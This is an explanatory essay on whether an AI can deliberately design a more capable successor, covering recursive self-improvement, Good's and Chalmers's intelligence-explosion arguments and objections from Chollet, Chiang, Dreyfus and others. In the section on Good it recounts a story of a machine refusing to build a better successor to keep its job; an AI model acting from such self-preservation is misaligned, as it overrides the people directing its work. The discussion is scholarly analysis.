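# Whether an AI can deliberately design a more capable successor, and what the AI winters show about design and learning

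## What it means for an AI to design its successor

Theorists have long asked whether an artificial intelligence (AI) could deliberately produce a system more capable than itself. A successor here is a new or modified AI system that an earlier AI system helped to produce. The statistician I. J. Good gave the question its best-known form in 1965, when he argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design still better machines. Hand-written AI has largely disappointed its makers, while nearly every prominent system of 2026 relies on trained AI. Whether that record counts against a machine designing a better machine depends a good deal on what "design" covers.

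### How people build AI systems

For its first decades, much of the field worked on symbolic AI, in which people write explicit symbols, rules and logic. A medical program might contain the rule "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, consider meningitis", which anyone could read in the program. This is top-down design, in which people specify a system's parts and knowledge directly from an understanding of how it should work. An AI winter is a period when funding and interest in AI fall after it fails to meet expectations. Historians usually date one to the mid-1970s and another to the late 1980s and early 1990s.

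A neural network, by contrast, is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a stretch of text, into an output, such as the likely next word, by multiplying and adding many internal numbers called weights. Engineers choose the architecture, the fixed plan of how many layers of arithmetic the network has and how they connect, but nobody writes the weights. The weights start as random values, and training adjusts them. A program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the wanted one, calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves them all by a small step. It repeats this with further examples, often many millions of times. An ability that appears through training without anyone having specified how it works is called an emergent capability.

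Training a model takes computation, or "compute", and the training method determines how capable a model a given amount of compute can produce. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces an example from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in which a better method is four times as efficient. With that method, 25 units of compute train a model that used to need 100, or 100 units train a model that would have needed 400. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network from 2012, fell by about a factor of three per year, mostly because of many small changes rather than single breakthroughs.

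A trained model usually runs inside a scaffold, an ordinary program that gives it tools, memory and instructions. For example, a scaffold can let a chatbot search the web. It can do the same for a research agent, an AI system that plans, codes and runs experiments over many steps.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which are then better at making the next ones.

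### Three meanings of "design"

A designer can write down a mind's contents, meaning the facts it holds and the rules it follows. A designer can also specify the process that produces the mind. For a neural network, this means choosing the architecture, the data, the score used in training and the rule for adjusting the weights. A third option is to leave a finished model's weights as they are and change the scaffold, which is the software around the model.

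A classical chess program looks ahead through moves and replies and scores each position it reaches with a hand-written formula. A simple formula counts a pawn as one point, a knight as three, a rook as five and a queen as nine. A programmer who knows that two bishops work well together can add half a point for having both. A person or machine that strengthens the program this way has to find out something true about chess and state it as a rule, so every line of the result has a known purpose.

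DeepMind's AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), had no such formula. It began with random weights and the rules of the game. Its network takes in a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. To pick a move, the program searches through possible continuations, using the network's estimates to focus on promising ones. The program plays games against itself, and training then adjusts the weights so that the network's move probabilities better match the results of the searches and its win estimates better match the results of the games. As the network improves, the search improves too and provides better targets for further training.

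AlphaZero's chess training took about 44 million games and roughly nine hours, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025). *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) reports that it then played 100 games against Stockfish, the strongest chess program at the time, which used a hand-written formula. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage came from judging positions better and choosing better which ones to examine, both of which depended on weights that nobody at DeepMind wrote.

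*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on self-improving robots, distinguishes between running an improvement mechanism, which includes any updates the mechanism produces, and making a "meta-level" update, which changes the mechanism itself (its objective or curriculum, for example) and keeps the change for later use. By that standard, the program did not design a better version of itself, because its 44 million games were one long run of a mechanism that people had designed. Suppose an engineer notices that the program keeps playing the same few openings against itself and so learns little about the rest of chess. She changes the procedure so that practice games start from varied positions, and every later training run uses the new procedure. Her change is a meta-level update, and designing it requires some understanding of how learning goes wrong but no opinion about chess strategy.

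AlphaZero's search is the chess counterpart of the scaffold. A programmer can give the search more simulations per move without changing the network. The network still returns the same estimates for the same position, but the program as a whole plays better.

Being able to do one of these does not imply being able to do the others, because each has different requirements. Writing the contents requires knowledge of the subject that can be stated as rules. Designing the training requires a usable score, enough compute and some idea of what helps a network learn. DeepMind had all three and still could not have written AlphaZero's weights by hand. Changing a scaffold may take only an afternoon of programming, and doing it successfully is weak evidence that the same designer could train a better model.

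A robotics experiment illustrates the last gap. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, had a language model write programs for a simulated two-armed robot, run them, read the record of what went wrong and revise them. The model's weights, prompts, tools and method of diagnosis stayed fixed. Four of seven tasks yielded programs good enough to keep, and those the team tested for reuse succeeded in 148 of 150 trials on new table layouts without any model running. In all eight controlled comparisons, revising the previous version beat writing a new one from scratch. The robot's programs improved over successive versions but the model that wrote them did not, and the paper claims no more than that.

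Showing that the improver itself has become better takes a different test, which Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) call a swap test in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. In the chess case, one would train two copies of the same starting network, one with the old self-play procedure and one with the new, give both the same budget, and compare the resulting players. Otherwise, one player might be stronger because it started from a better network or had more practice. Chen and colleagues read 90 studies that describe their own systems as RSI. Of the 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four compared an earlier and a later procedure from identical starting points at a matched budget. Most of the claims about better improvers therefore rest on evidence that could also be explained by an unchanged improver making a better product.

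### Deliberate design and full understanding

A change is deliberate if someone or something aimed at a result and chose the change for reasons. This doesn't require understanding how the result works. An eighteenth-century plant breeder who crossed two wheats to get larger grain had reasons for picking those parents but knew nothing about genes. Natural selection produced capable animals without any aim, so the changes it made were not deliberate.

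DeepMind made AlphaZero much as a breeder would, setting out to produce a strong player and choosing self-play as the means. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* reports a widespread feeling among chess players that the program had grasped neglected aspects of the game, and its habit of pushing the pawn at the edge of the board seems to have spread to top human play. Its designers had not put those ideas in. If design required full understanding of the result, DeepMind did not design AlphaZero, and no company has designed its language models. One can use the word that strictly, but the definition would then settle whether an AI can design its successor, regardless of what machines do.

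The phrase "for reasons" is harder to apply to a machine. A modest test is whether the machine chooses a change based on evidence about what would help, so that different evidence would have led to a different change. A program that alters a design at random and keeps whatever scores higher passes only in part, because people gave the overall search an aim but no single alteration has a reason behind it. A system called A-Evolve-Training comes closer. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, researchers set it to improve a language model with 30 billion parameters (mostly weights), and over four rounds it tried different training techniques and used the results to plan the next experiments. The gains were modest and people had set the goal, but the system's later choices depended on earlier results, so it roughly meets the test. Whether it had reasons in some richer sense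 is a question for the philosophy of mind, and the answer would not change how well the successor performs.

### Degrees of AI involvement

AI's role in development can range from a chatbot writing ten lines of code for a person to a machine building its successor alone. *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 preprint by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere, divides this range into five levels, which CNA outlines in *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. At the lowest level, an AI system carries out improvement procedures that human engineers designed. At the next, it chooses how to improve. At later levels, it also determines what new information or experience it needs, and adapts to changes after its release. At the top, it keeps refining the methods by which AI improves. The preprint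 also requires that an improvement outlast a single task and pass to successor systems, so a chatbot that corrects one of its own answers does not count.

AlphaZero's self-play would rank lowest on this scale, however strong a player it produced. A system that picked its own training recipe would rank one step higher, and one that worked out which kinds of position it had practised too little would rank above that. The engineer's change to the openings would rank highest if a machine made such changes repeatedly and each one helped it find the next.

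The levels measure how much of the work a machine directs, regardless of which part of the system changes. Bai and colleagues place their robot loop at the first three levels because it carries out improvements, chooses a strategy and gathers experience, although the model's weights never change. A system could therefore move partway up the scale by rewriting programs, without ever training a better network.

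Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AI generating better and better AIs by itself is "nonsense". He pointed out that systems have refined their performance through feedback for decades, and that the hard part is conducting the research that leads to a more powerful successor. This is a fair warning against treating A-Evolve-Training as a small version of the top level. He also held that a system cannot recursively improve unless it can enhance its own hardware, which is a stricter requirement than human engineers have had to meet. The yearly threefold gain that Genewein and colleagues report came from better methods rather than better hardware, though the experiments behind it did use growing amounts of compute. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, told the same outlet that the preprint describes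 a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious last model that humans built.

Companies do not agree on where along this range RSI begins. The definitions in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, run from any use of AI to help improve models to AI doing that work with full autonomy. RSI is years old under the broad definition. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, notes in the report that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "full recursive self-improvement" for the strict case, in which systems can build their own successors. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reported in June 2026 that no system could yet do so without significant human involvement.

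Researchers' definitions of RSI vary just as much. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models RSI as a property of a whole research operation, which may still include human researchers. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky reserved the term for self-improvement that increases the capacity to improve, which excludes a system that only gets better at its tasks. Two people who agree on every fact about a laboratory can therefore disagree on whether RSI is under way there. The definition that opens with AI systems that "help" make better ones falls between these two, because it allows human involvement but requires each generation to be better than the last at making the next.

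### Three positions

One view is that a capable enough machine can design a better one, because designing machines is a task that intelligence performs. A second is that nobody can design intelligence from the top down, as the failures of hand-built AI suggest, and that a machine would do no better than people did. A third is that a person or a machine designs the training, and the training produces the successor.

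## The case that a capable enough machine can design a better one

Good argued in a single paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that machines could design better machines, and later versions of the argument mostly fill in steps he left out.

### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. His argument then runs as follows:

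1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Few people would dispute the first premise, and the second is true by definition. The third follows from them, but it only compares the machine with people and doesn't establish that the machine could design something better than itself. Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010), a philosopher's reconstruction of the argument, supplies the missing step. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it is one of the things people can design. A better designer than people could make something better than the best machine people can make, and so something better than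 itself.

The added step depends on a comparison that Good's definition doesn't support. He compared the machine with individual people, but thousands of people will probably design the first ultraintelligent machine, using chip factories, earlier software and published research. A machine could be a far better engineer than anyone in a laboratory and still be worse than the whole laboratory. It would meet Good's definition without being able to design its equal, let alone a better machine.

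The definition also assumes that intellectual activities can be ranked, so that one system can be called better at all of them. It does not settle whether anyone can build such a machine, and Good argued only briefly that someone could. He was responding to B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be a poor investment, but thought it "fairly probable" that for double the cost it could be ultraintelligent. He gave no calculation for the factor of two. According to Chalmers, Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

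Good considered one way the process might stall. In a science fiction story he had read, a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. It may have no reason to refuse these upgrades, since they wouldn't replace it.

### Von Neumann's threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann argued in lectures in the late 1940s that an automaton above a certain threshold of complexity can produce others as complex as itself, or more so. Only below that threshold, he argued, must a maker be more complicated than what it makes, as a lathe is more complicated than the bolts it cuts. One reason to doubt that a machine can design a better one is the feeling that this rule applies to every maker. If it did, each generation of machine-made machines would be simpler than the one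 before.

Von Neumann imagined a machine surrounded by spare parts. One component reads a tape and assembles whatever the tape describes. Another copies tapes. A controller runs the assembler, then the copier, and puts the copied tape into the new machine. If the tape describes the whole apparatus, the machine builds a complete duplicate of itself, which can use its own tape to do the same.

Now suppose the tape also describes an arm that the parent lacks. The parent builds an offspring that has the arm and carries the longer tape. It can do this because it uses the tape twice, first as instructions to follow and then as text to copy. It does not need to understand what the tape describes.

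That removes the supposed rule against machines making more complex machines, but it leaves open where the better description on the tape comes from. In living things, copying errors and natural selection supply it without a designer. A machine that deliberately designs its successor has to write the new description itself. Von Neumann's argument is about construction, so we still need an argument like Good's to show that a machine could do this.

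### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers broke the argument into steps so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
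2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to go ahead. The machine's reluctance in Good's story would be one, and Chalmers thought motivational defeaters like this were the most likely to occur.

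Chalmers supported the first premise partly by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, ought to manage it faster. He later gave this argument a secondary role in a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, also called *The Singularity*. Two of the commentators, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, had pointed out that intelligence might evolve extremely rarely, and that anyone able to ask how often it evolves would still be living somewhere it had.

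### Extendible methods

The second premise depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that is easy to improve so that it produces more intelligent ones. If people reach human-level AI by such a method, they can soon build AI that exceeds human level.

He counted direct programming as extendible because almost every program could be improved. Machine learning qualifies because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Artificial evolution, which breeds programs through variation and selection, qualifies because engineers can change the selection procedure or run the process for more generations.

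Biological reproduction is the standard way of making human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously a method that can be improved to produce greater intelligence. Parents who get better at reproducing do not have cleverer children. Genetic engineering might change this, but only by adding a step that ordinary reproduction lacks.

Brain emulation, which means simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, is a less obvious case. Making the simulation more accurate improves it only until it thinks as well as the original brain. Faster hardware would make it think faster, but Chalmers did not count speed alone as intelligence. Engineers could alter the emulation to make it cleverer, or study it to learn how thinking works, but they would then be using a different method from emulation.

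By this definition, the second premise is nearly automatic once somebody reaches AI by an extendible method. The question is whether people, or machines, will be able to "easily" improve the method that works. Genewein and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of three each year, which suggests that training neural networks is improvable in practice. But that progress took a great many researchers more than a decade, so it counts as "easily" only if the word is read loosely.

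Drew McDermott, an AI researcher among the commentators, objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers agreed that a single method would probably not get from AI to AI++. But the second premise needs only a small extension, enough to get past human level, and the third doesn't depend on extendibility. He expected more intelligent systems to find new methods as the old ones reached their limits.

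### The proportionality thesis

The third premise depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, which holds that more intelligence brings proportionately more ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that people can build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that machine can build another that is 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 49 generations, the latest machine would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as its human designers, on whatever scale makes such multiples meaningful. If each generation were twice as intelligent as the last, seven generations would be enough.

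Chalmers needed the thesis to hold for only one class of systems, over enough generations to reach superintelligence. Designing a single more capable successor requires only the first step. The philosopher David Thorstad, who criticises what he calls the singularity hypothesis, describes it as starting from the supposition that artificial agents will gain the ability to improve their own intelligence, and then adding a claim about accelerating growth. Someone can accept the supposition without accepting the claim about growth.

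Chalmers offered little direct evidence for the thesis. He pointed out that small differences in design ability between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. His example was Alan Turing, who helped originate the computer, while an average person designs nothing comparable. But Turing is one case, and he built on other people's mathematics and engineering. Chalmers also listed ways the thesis could fail, including diminishing returns and the possibility that more intelligent systems are no better at design. In 2012 he wrote that the prospects for an intelligence explosion may depend largely on this thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had focused on it.

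He also gave a version for readers who doubt that intelligence is one measurable thing. In it, he replaces intelligence with a specific ability, such as programming. The argument then requires that people can create a system that programs better than they do, and that better programmers are proportionately better at creating programmers. Other abilities, such as scientific reasoning, also improve, but only if they are linked to programming or if better programmers can build systems that have them.

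On this version, a system well below human level overall could start the process if it were good at improving itself or at designing other systems. Chalmers thought humans were the clearest case of a system able to do this and was unsure whether anything less intelligent could. Still, the argument does not require a machine that surpasses people at everything, as Good's does.

### Can one mind do the work?

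François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, argued against the idea in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* (2018) quotes the essay's central observation that, out of billions of human brains, none has designed an intelligence greater than its own. Chollet concluded that a single human lifetime is not enough to design one.

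This is weak statistical evidence. Nearly all of those billions of people lived before computers existed, and very few of the rest tried to build an AI, so they can hardly count as billions of failed attempts. The same reasoning in 1900 would have led to the false conclusion that nobody could build an aeroplane.

Chollet held that civilisation, with its books, computers and institutions, may eventually produce AI more intelligent than a single human. Each such AI would be in our position, able to contribute to the next advance but unable to make it alone. He therefore accepted something close to Chalmers's first two premises but rejected the third. He also identified the weak point in Good's argument, the assumption that a machine surpassing any individual must also surpass whatever produced it.

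Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He argued that we can learn little about the limits of minds from the limits of individual humans, because people are all built to much the same plan. Someone who studied only chimpanzees, and noticed that the cleverest had never built a rocket, would be wrong to conclude that humans couldn't reach the Moon.

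His main counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Human players had accumulated their knowledge of the game over many generations and recorded it in books and past games. No single person could have reinvented it all and then beaten the best players. AlphaGo Zero did so in three days by playing against itself. To show that adding more minds can be an inefficient way to solve a problem, Yudkowsky also cited a game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves through an online forum, led by four chess masters.

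AlphaGo Zero refutes the general rule that no single system can get further than civilisation has. It's less clear that it shows much about designing AI, because Go has fixed rules, a computer can easily play it millions of times, and every game ends with a definite winner. People at DeepMind also designed the program's learning procedure. Chollet can therefore still say that AI research is different, but he would need to explain what makes it different, as Yudkowsky asked him to.

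A simpler answer to Chollet is that even if design takes a civilisation, machines can be numerous, since a company can run many copies of one trained model at once. Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agreed with parts of Chollet's essay but noted that a simulated population of average humans, if it were larger and faster than the real one, would speed up scientific discovery. Barak did not expect progress to come that way. He thought science would keep accelerating because people use its results to build better tools. Still, Chollet's objection to a lone machine surpassing the society that built it applies much less to a large population of machines with access to the same libraries, laboratories and chip factories.

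### Does more intelligence mean better design?

Chollet also offered evidence against something like the proportionality thesis. Mind Matters quotes him as saying that the link between IQ and success breaks down at high IQs, so a person with an IQ of 170 is no more likely to have a great impact in their field than one with an IQ of 130. He gave the physicist Richard Feynman's reported score of 126 as an example. If extra intelligence stops helping human scientists, it might also stop helping machines that design machines.

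This evidence at least addresses the right question, and it points the opposite way from Chalmers's example of Turing, but it covers a narrow range. Yudkowsky noted that even the most gifted people did not have brains a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than normal, so their careers cannot show what such a brain would achieve. Neither IQ scores nor Turing's life can settle how design ability would vary across machines that differ from one another far more than people do.

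Another of Chollet's objections is aimed at the assumption that minds can be ranked at all. He argued that no intelligence is truly general, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied with the case of predicting a biased coin. One could always give heads a 73 per cent chance, which is ideal for one particular coin and poor for most others. Or one could use Laplace's rule of succession, which gives heads a probability of

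(heads so far + 1) / (total flips so far + 2).

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a five-sixths chance. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives about two-thirds. It adapts to a coin with any bias, so it is more general than the fixed guess. A person is more general still, and would notice if the coin kept repeating heads, tails, tails, while Laplace's rule would settle on a one-third chance of heads for every toss. Averaged over every possible sequence, most of which have no pattern, none of these predictors has an advantage. But the world has many patterns, so some methods are better over a wide range of problems. This allows a rough ranking of minds, though hardly a precise scale on which "10 per cent more intelligent" has a clear meaning.

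In a later interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, François Chollet said that intelligence comes from the interaction of a brain, a body and an environment, so improving the brain alone soon runs into a bottleneck elsewhere. Chalmers had already answered a similar objection in 2012. If a body and a culture are necessary, he wrote, engineers can build them in, for example by giving an AI a robot body and placing it among other intelligent systems. On this view, a better successor is still possible, but its designer would have to improve its surroundings as well as its mind, and bodies and laboratories can't be copied as easily as software.

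### Is it true by definition?

In a 2021 *New Yorker* essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, the science fiction author Ted Chiang objected to the form of Good's argument. Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, reports his thesis that an intelligence explosion looks less plausible the more one examines the assumptions behind it. Chiang argued that Good, like the eleventh-century theologian Anselm in his proof of God's existence, gets much of his conclusion from a definition. Anselm defined God as the greatest being anyone can conceive, reasoned that a being is greater if it exists in reality than if it exists only in the mind, and concluded that God must exist.

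He is right about the second premise. Good defined his machine as better than people at everything intellectual, so it is better at designing machines by definition. But Anselm concluded that something exists, whereas Good concluded only what an ultraintelligent machine could do if someone built one. The comparison is a stronger objection to Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because that claim also requires assumptions about how much better each machine could make the next, and a definition can't supply them.

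Anselm's contemporary, the monk Gaunilo, replied by using the same reasoning to prove that a perfect island exists. Chalmers recounts a similar parody of Good's argument, which a teacher suggested to him after a talk at Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow.

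Nobody expects a teaching explosion, so something must be wrong with the parody. Chalmers suggested that we may have no way of producing a superteacher. Also, a teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and the limits of the pupils' brains would eventually stop the process. These are failures of extendibility and proportionality. Good's argument has the same form, so it needs both conditions to hold for AI design, and people can investigate empirically whether they do.

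The Mac Observer's *The Singularity* quotes another of Chiang's doubts, about how far anyone can improve a system for every possible situation at once. He allowed that some improvement is possible but said that an intelligence explosion implies essentially no limit to it. Chalmers's version doesn't imply that, since it requires only a finite number of steps. A single better successor requires only the limited improvement that Chiang allowed. De Vries's *Until Its Time Comes* reports with approval Chiang's further claim that recursive self-improvement happens at the level of civilisation, not of individuals. Chollet makes the same point, and a large population of machines answers Chiang to the same extent as it answers Chollet.

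### Objections that would rule it out altogether

Selmer Bringsjord, another commentator on Chalmers's paper, argued from the theory of computation that an ordinary computer cannot create a machine of a more powerful class, one that can solve problems no ordinary computer could solve in any amount of time. He concluded that ordinary AI could never lead to superintelligence, which would make at least one of Chalmers's premises false. Chalmers replied that superintelligence doesn't require a more powerful class of machine. If humans are ordinary computers in this sense, so are mice, and the whole range from a mouse to Einstein lies within one class. Bringsjord had given no reason to think that humans are near the top of that class.

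Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, argued that nobody could design a system of greater than human intelligence without complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. If he is right, the second premise fails for human designers, and a machine would presumably need the same complete understanding of itself. Chalmers answered that people could emulate a brain without much theory and then learn by experimenting on it. He added that machine learning and artificial evolution may reach intelligence by a route quite unlike the human one. He had already written in 2010 that he doubted direct programming would be the method that succeeded. His case for machines that design better machines therefore doesn't depend on any human or machine first understanding how intelligence works and writing it down.

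## The case that intelligence cannot be designed from the top down

Chalmers doubted that people would create AI by programming it directly. Others have argued that nobody could, and their arguments cover machine designers as well as human ones. Most apply only to a design that its creator understands part by part, but one of them would rule out any designed successor, including a trained one.

### Too complicated to understand

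The historian of technology George Dyson (2019), in *The Third Law*, holds that any system simple enough to understand is too simple to behave intelligently. Top-down design requires understanding, so on this view it can't produce an intelligent system. A more intelligent designer wouldn't obviously do better, because a mind would have to fit a complete model of itself into one part of itself, and a model of a better mind would presumably take up even more room.

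This assumes that one mind must understand the whole design. No engineer understands every part of an airliner. One team understands the wings and another the engines, and each needs only a few facts about the other's work. A mind may not divide up so neatly, but Dyson offers no proof of this. Intelligence may also be simpler than it looks. In LibreTexts' *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence*, the physicist Michael Nielsen warns against ruling this out, because scientists have often found a few simple ideas that explain something that seemed hopelessly complex.

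Dyson himself points out a loophole, which is that people can build a thing without understanding it. He finds this worrying, and it removes the comfort some people take in thinking that superhuman machines can't arrive until we understand intelligence. It also means that his argument rules out only designing an intelligence from an understanding of how it works.

Engineers usually start from the behaviour they want and keep to systems whose behaviour they can predict, whereas nature is under no such constraint, according to Wolfram Science, the website of Stephen Wolfram's book *A New Kind of Science*. Wolfram's best-known example, Rule 30, starts with a single black square in a row of white ones and produces each new row from the one above. If the square directly above or the one to its right is black, the new square takes the opposite colour to the square above and to the left. Otherwise,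 it takes the same colour as that square. The rule is simple, but the pattern soon becomes so irregular that its central column looks random. Complexity is therefore easy to produce without understanding, though most of it is useless.

### Know-how that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that skilled people don't work by following rules. A cyclist stays upright without being able to say how, and a chess master sees which part of the board matters before working out any moves. If the skill isn't a set of rules, a programmer can't interview the expert, collect the rules and write them into a program.

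Beyond the difficulty of interviewing experts, Dreyfus argued that every rule has exceptions that take judgment to recognize. A fever and a stiff neck suggest meningitis, but a doctor has to judge whether the stiff neck counts, since the patient may have flu and have slept awkwardly on a train. A programmer can add a rule for that case, but the new rule will have exceptions too, and so will the rules for those exceptions. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they already have a sense of the situation, which comes from living in the world with a body and with things they care about. He expected explicit rules to succeed in simple games that a computer can work through completely, and to fail in everyday life.

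Some of Dreyfus's other arguments were weaker. Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, mocked several of them in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a draft reply to Dreyfus's papers of 1965 and 1967. Papert's favourite was the claim that an arm controlled by a digital computer couldn't be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. That would be a limit of 1967 computers that a faster one might remove, whereas the regress of rules doesn't depend on speed.

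A better reply to Dreyfus is that a machine doesn't have to do a task the way people do it. Stockfish's hand-written formula contained nothing like a master's feel for a position, but the program searched so many positions that it played better than any human. That counts against Dreyfus, who accepted that chess could be reduced to rules in principle but thought it had too many possibilities for a program to manage in practice. His case is stronger for subjects less tidy than games. Many expert systems built from rules like the one about meningitis later failed, which fits his prediction.

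Dreyfus's argument does not rule out training, because a trained network can acquire a skill without anyone spelling it out. But in a 1988 essay with his brother Stuart, he argued that a network would generalise from examples as people do only if it shared much of the human brain's structure, along with human needs and a human body. Those requirements are demanding, but a designer could try to meet them, and they apply only if the successor has to generalise as people do.

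### The only known example

The third argument starts from the history of human intelligence, the only general intelligence we know of, which came from evolution and learning without a blueprint. Daniel Hillis, who designed the Connection Machine, a computer with 65,536 processors working at once, illustrates this with a parable in *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden* (1988). In his story, apes imitate each other's sounds, and the catchiest "songs" spread. Some songs come to accompany particular activities, so an ape that listens carefully can tell that another has found food. Apes with better memories then do better, so the songs can grow in number and complexity. Eventually the songs become human culture and the apes become people, without anyone planning either.

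Hillis tells the reader to treat this as a story, not a theory. Even if it were true, a single case couldn't show that there is no other way to make a mind. The Wright brothers designed their aeroplane, even though flight in birds had evolved. Still, nobody who proposes writing a mind out in full has an example of one made that way.

Hillis doesn't think it is practical to connect enough artificial neurons and wait for intelligence to emerge, as a snowflake emerges from water molecules. He calls the idea seductive because it would let people build intelligence without first understanding it, but he objects that "emergence" doesn't specify what to connect or explain why it would work.

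He therefore asks how much a builder would need to know, starting with how much storage to provide. People memorise random syllables at no more than about 100 bits a second, so a 20-year-old who had learned at that rate for 16 hours a day would know less than 50 billion bits. Real learning is slower, and Hillis settles on about a billion bits, give or take a factor of 100. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 2.8 trillion bits, 28 times the top of his range. The comparison is rough, because Hillis was estimating the least storage that could hold one person's knowledge. But it suggests a builder who relied on his figure would have made a network much too small.

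The builder also needs to understand some principles, though perhaps not many. Hillis gives the example of fluid flow, which physicists can simulate without calculating the real forces between molecules. They use identical particles that all move at the same speed along a grid of hexagons and bounce off each other. The collisions conserve energy and the number of particles but are otherwise unrealistic, yet the simulation produces whirlpools and turbulence like those in real fluids. Hillis adds that the physicists knew which features they could leave out because they knew a lot about fluids.

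Hillis concludes that "even a little understanding could go a long way". The argument from evolution therefore rules out, at most, designing a blueprint for intelligence, and Hillis uses it to work out what a designer should specify instead. He guesses that the resulting system would not be intelligent at first and people would have to teach it, much as they teach a child.

### Minds as complex systems

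Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, make a much broader claim. They set the bar low, at the intelligence of an insect, which they define as the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce. Their argument has five steps:

1. An intelligent agent has to cope with an open environment, such as a city street.
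2. Complex systems, including people, animals and the weather, produce what happens there.
3. To build an agent for such an environment, engineers need a mathematical model, which they can write by hand or obtain by training.
4. No existing mathematics can model complex systems adequately.
5. So nobody can build an agent with even an insect's intelligence, let alone a person's.

The fourth step rests on a contrast between complex systems and machines such as steam engines. The set of variables that describes a steam engine, called its phase space, is fixed, whereas a complex system can gain new variables, as a child does when she learns to swim. A steam engine is also ergodic, which means that, over a long enough period, the time it spends in each region of its phase space is proportional to the region's size. A sample of its behaviour is therefore a good guide to the rest. Children in a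 playground form patterns too, but these can change at any moment for many reasons, so a sample may be a poor guide. An engine also works in much the same way wherever it is, while an animal may behave differently in a new place.

Landgrebe and Smith apply this to training as well as to hand-written models, because a network trained on unrepresentative samples will eventually receive input it can't handle. They also reject Chalmers's suggestion that people could reproduce what evolution did. They argue that nobody knows how to engineer the drive to survive or imitate the pressures that shaped it, and that imitating evolution would be harder than imitating intelligence directly. If they are right, no person or machine could design an intelligent successor by any of these methods unless mathematics and physics changed fundamentally. They do expect useful "narrow AI" for particular tasks.

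The weak point is the word "adequately". Landgrebe and Smith need to show that a rough model will never be good enough, but their mathematics shows only that no model will be exact. Weather forecasts go wrong after a week or two, yet a pilot can still rely on this afternoon's. Insects survive without an exact model of anything. An agent doesn't need to predict its environment exactly either, because it can act on a rough estimate, look again and correct itself.

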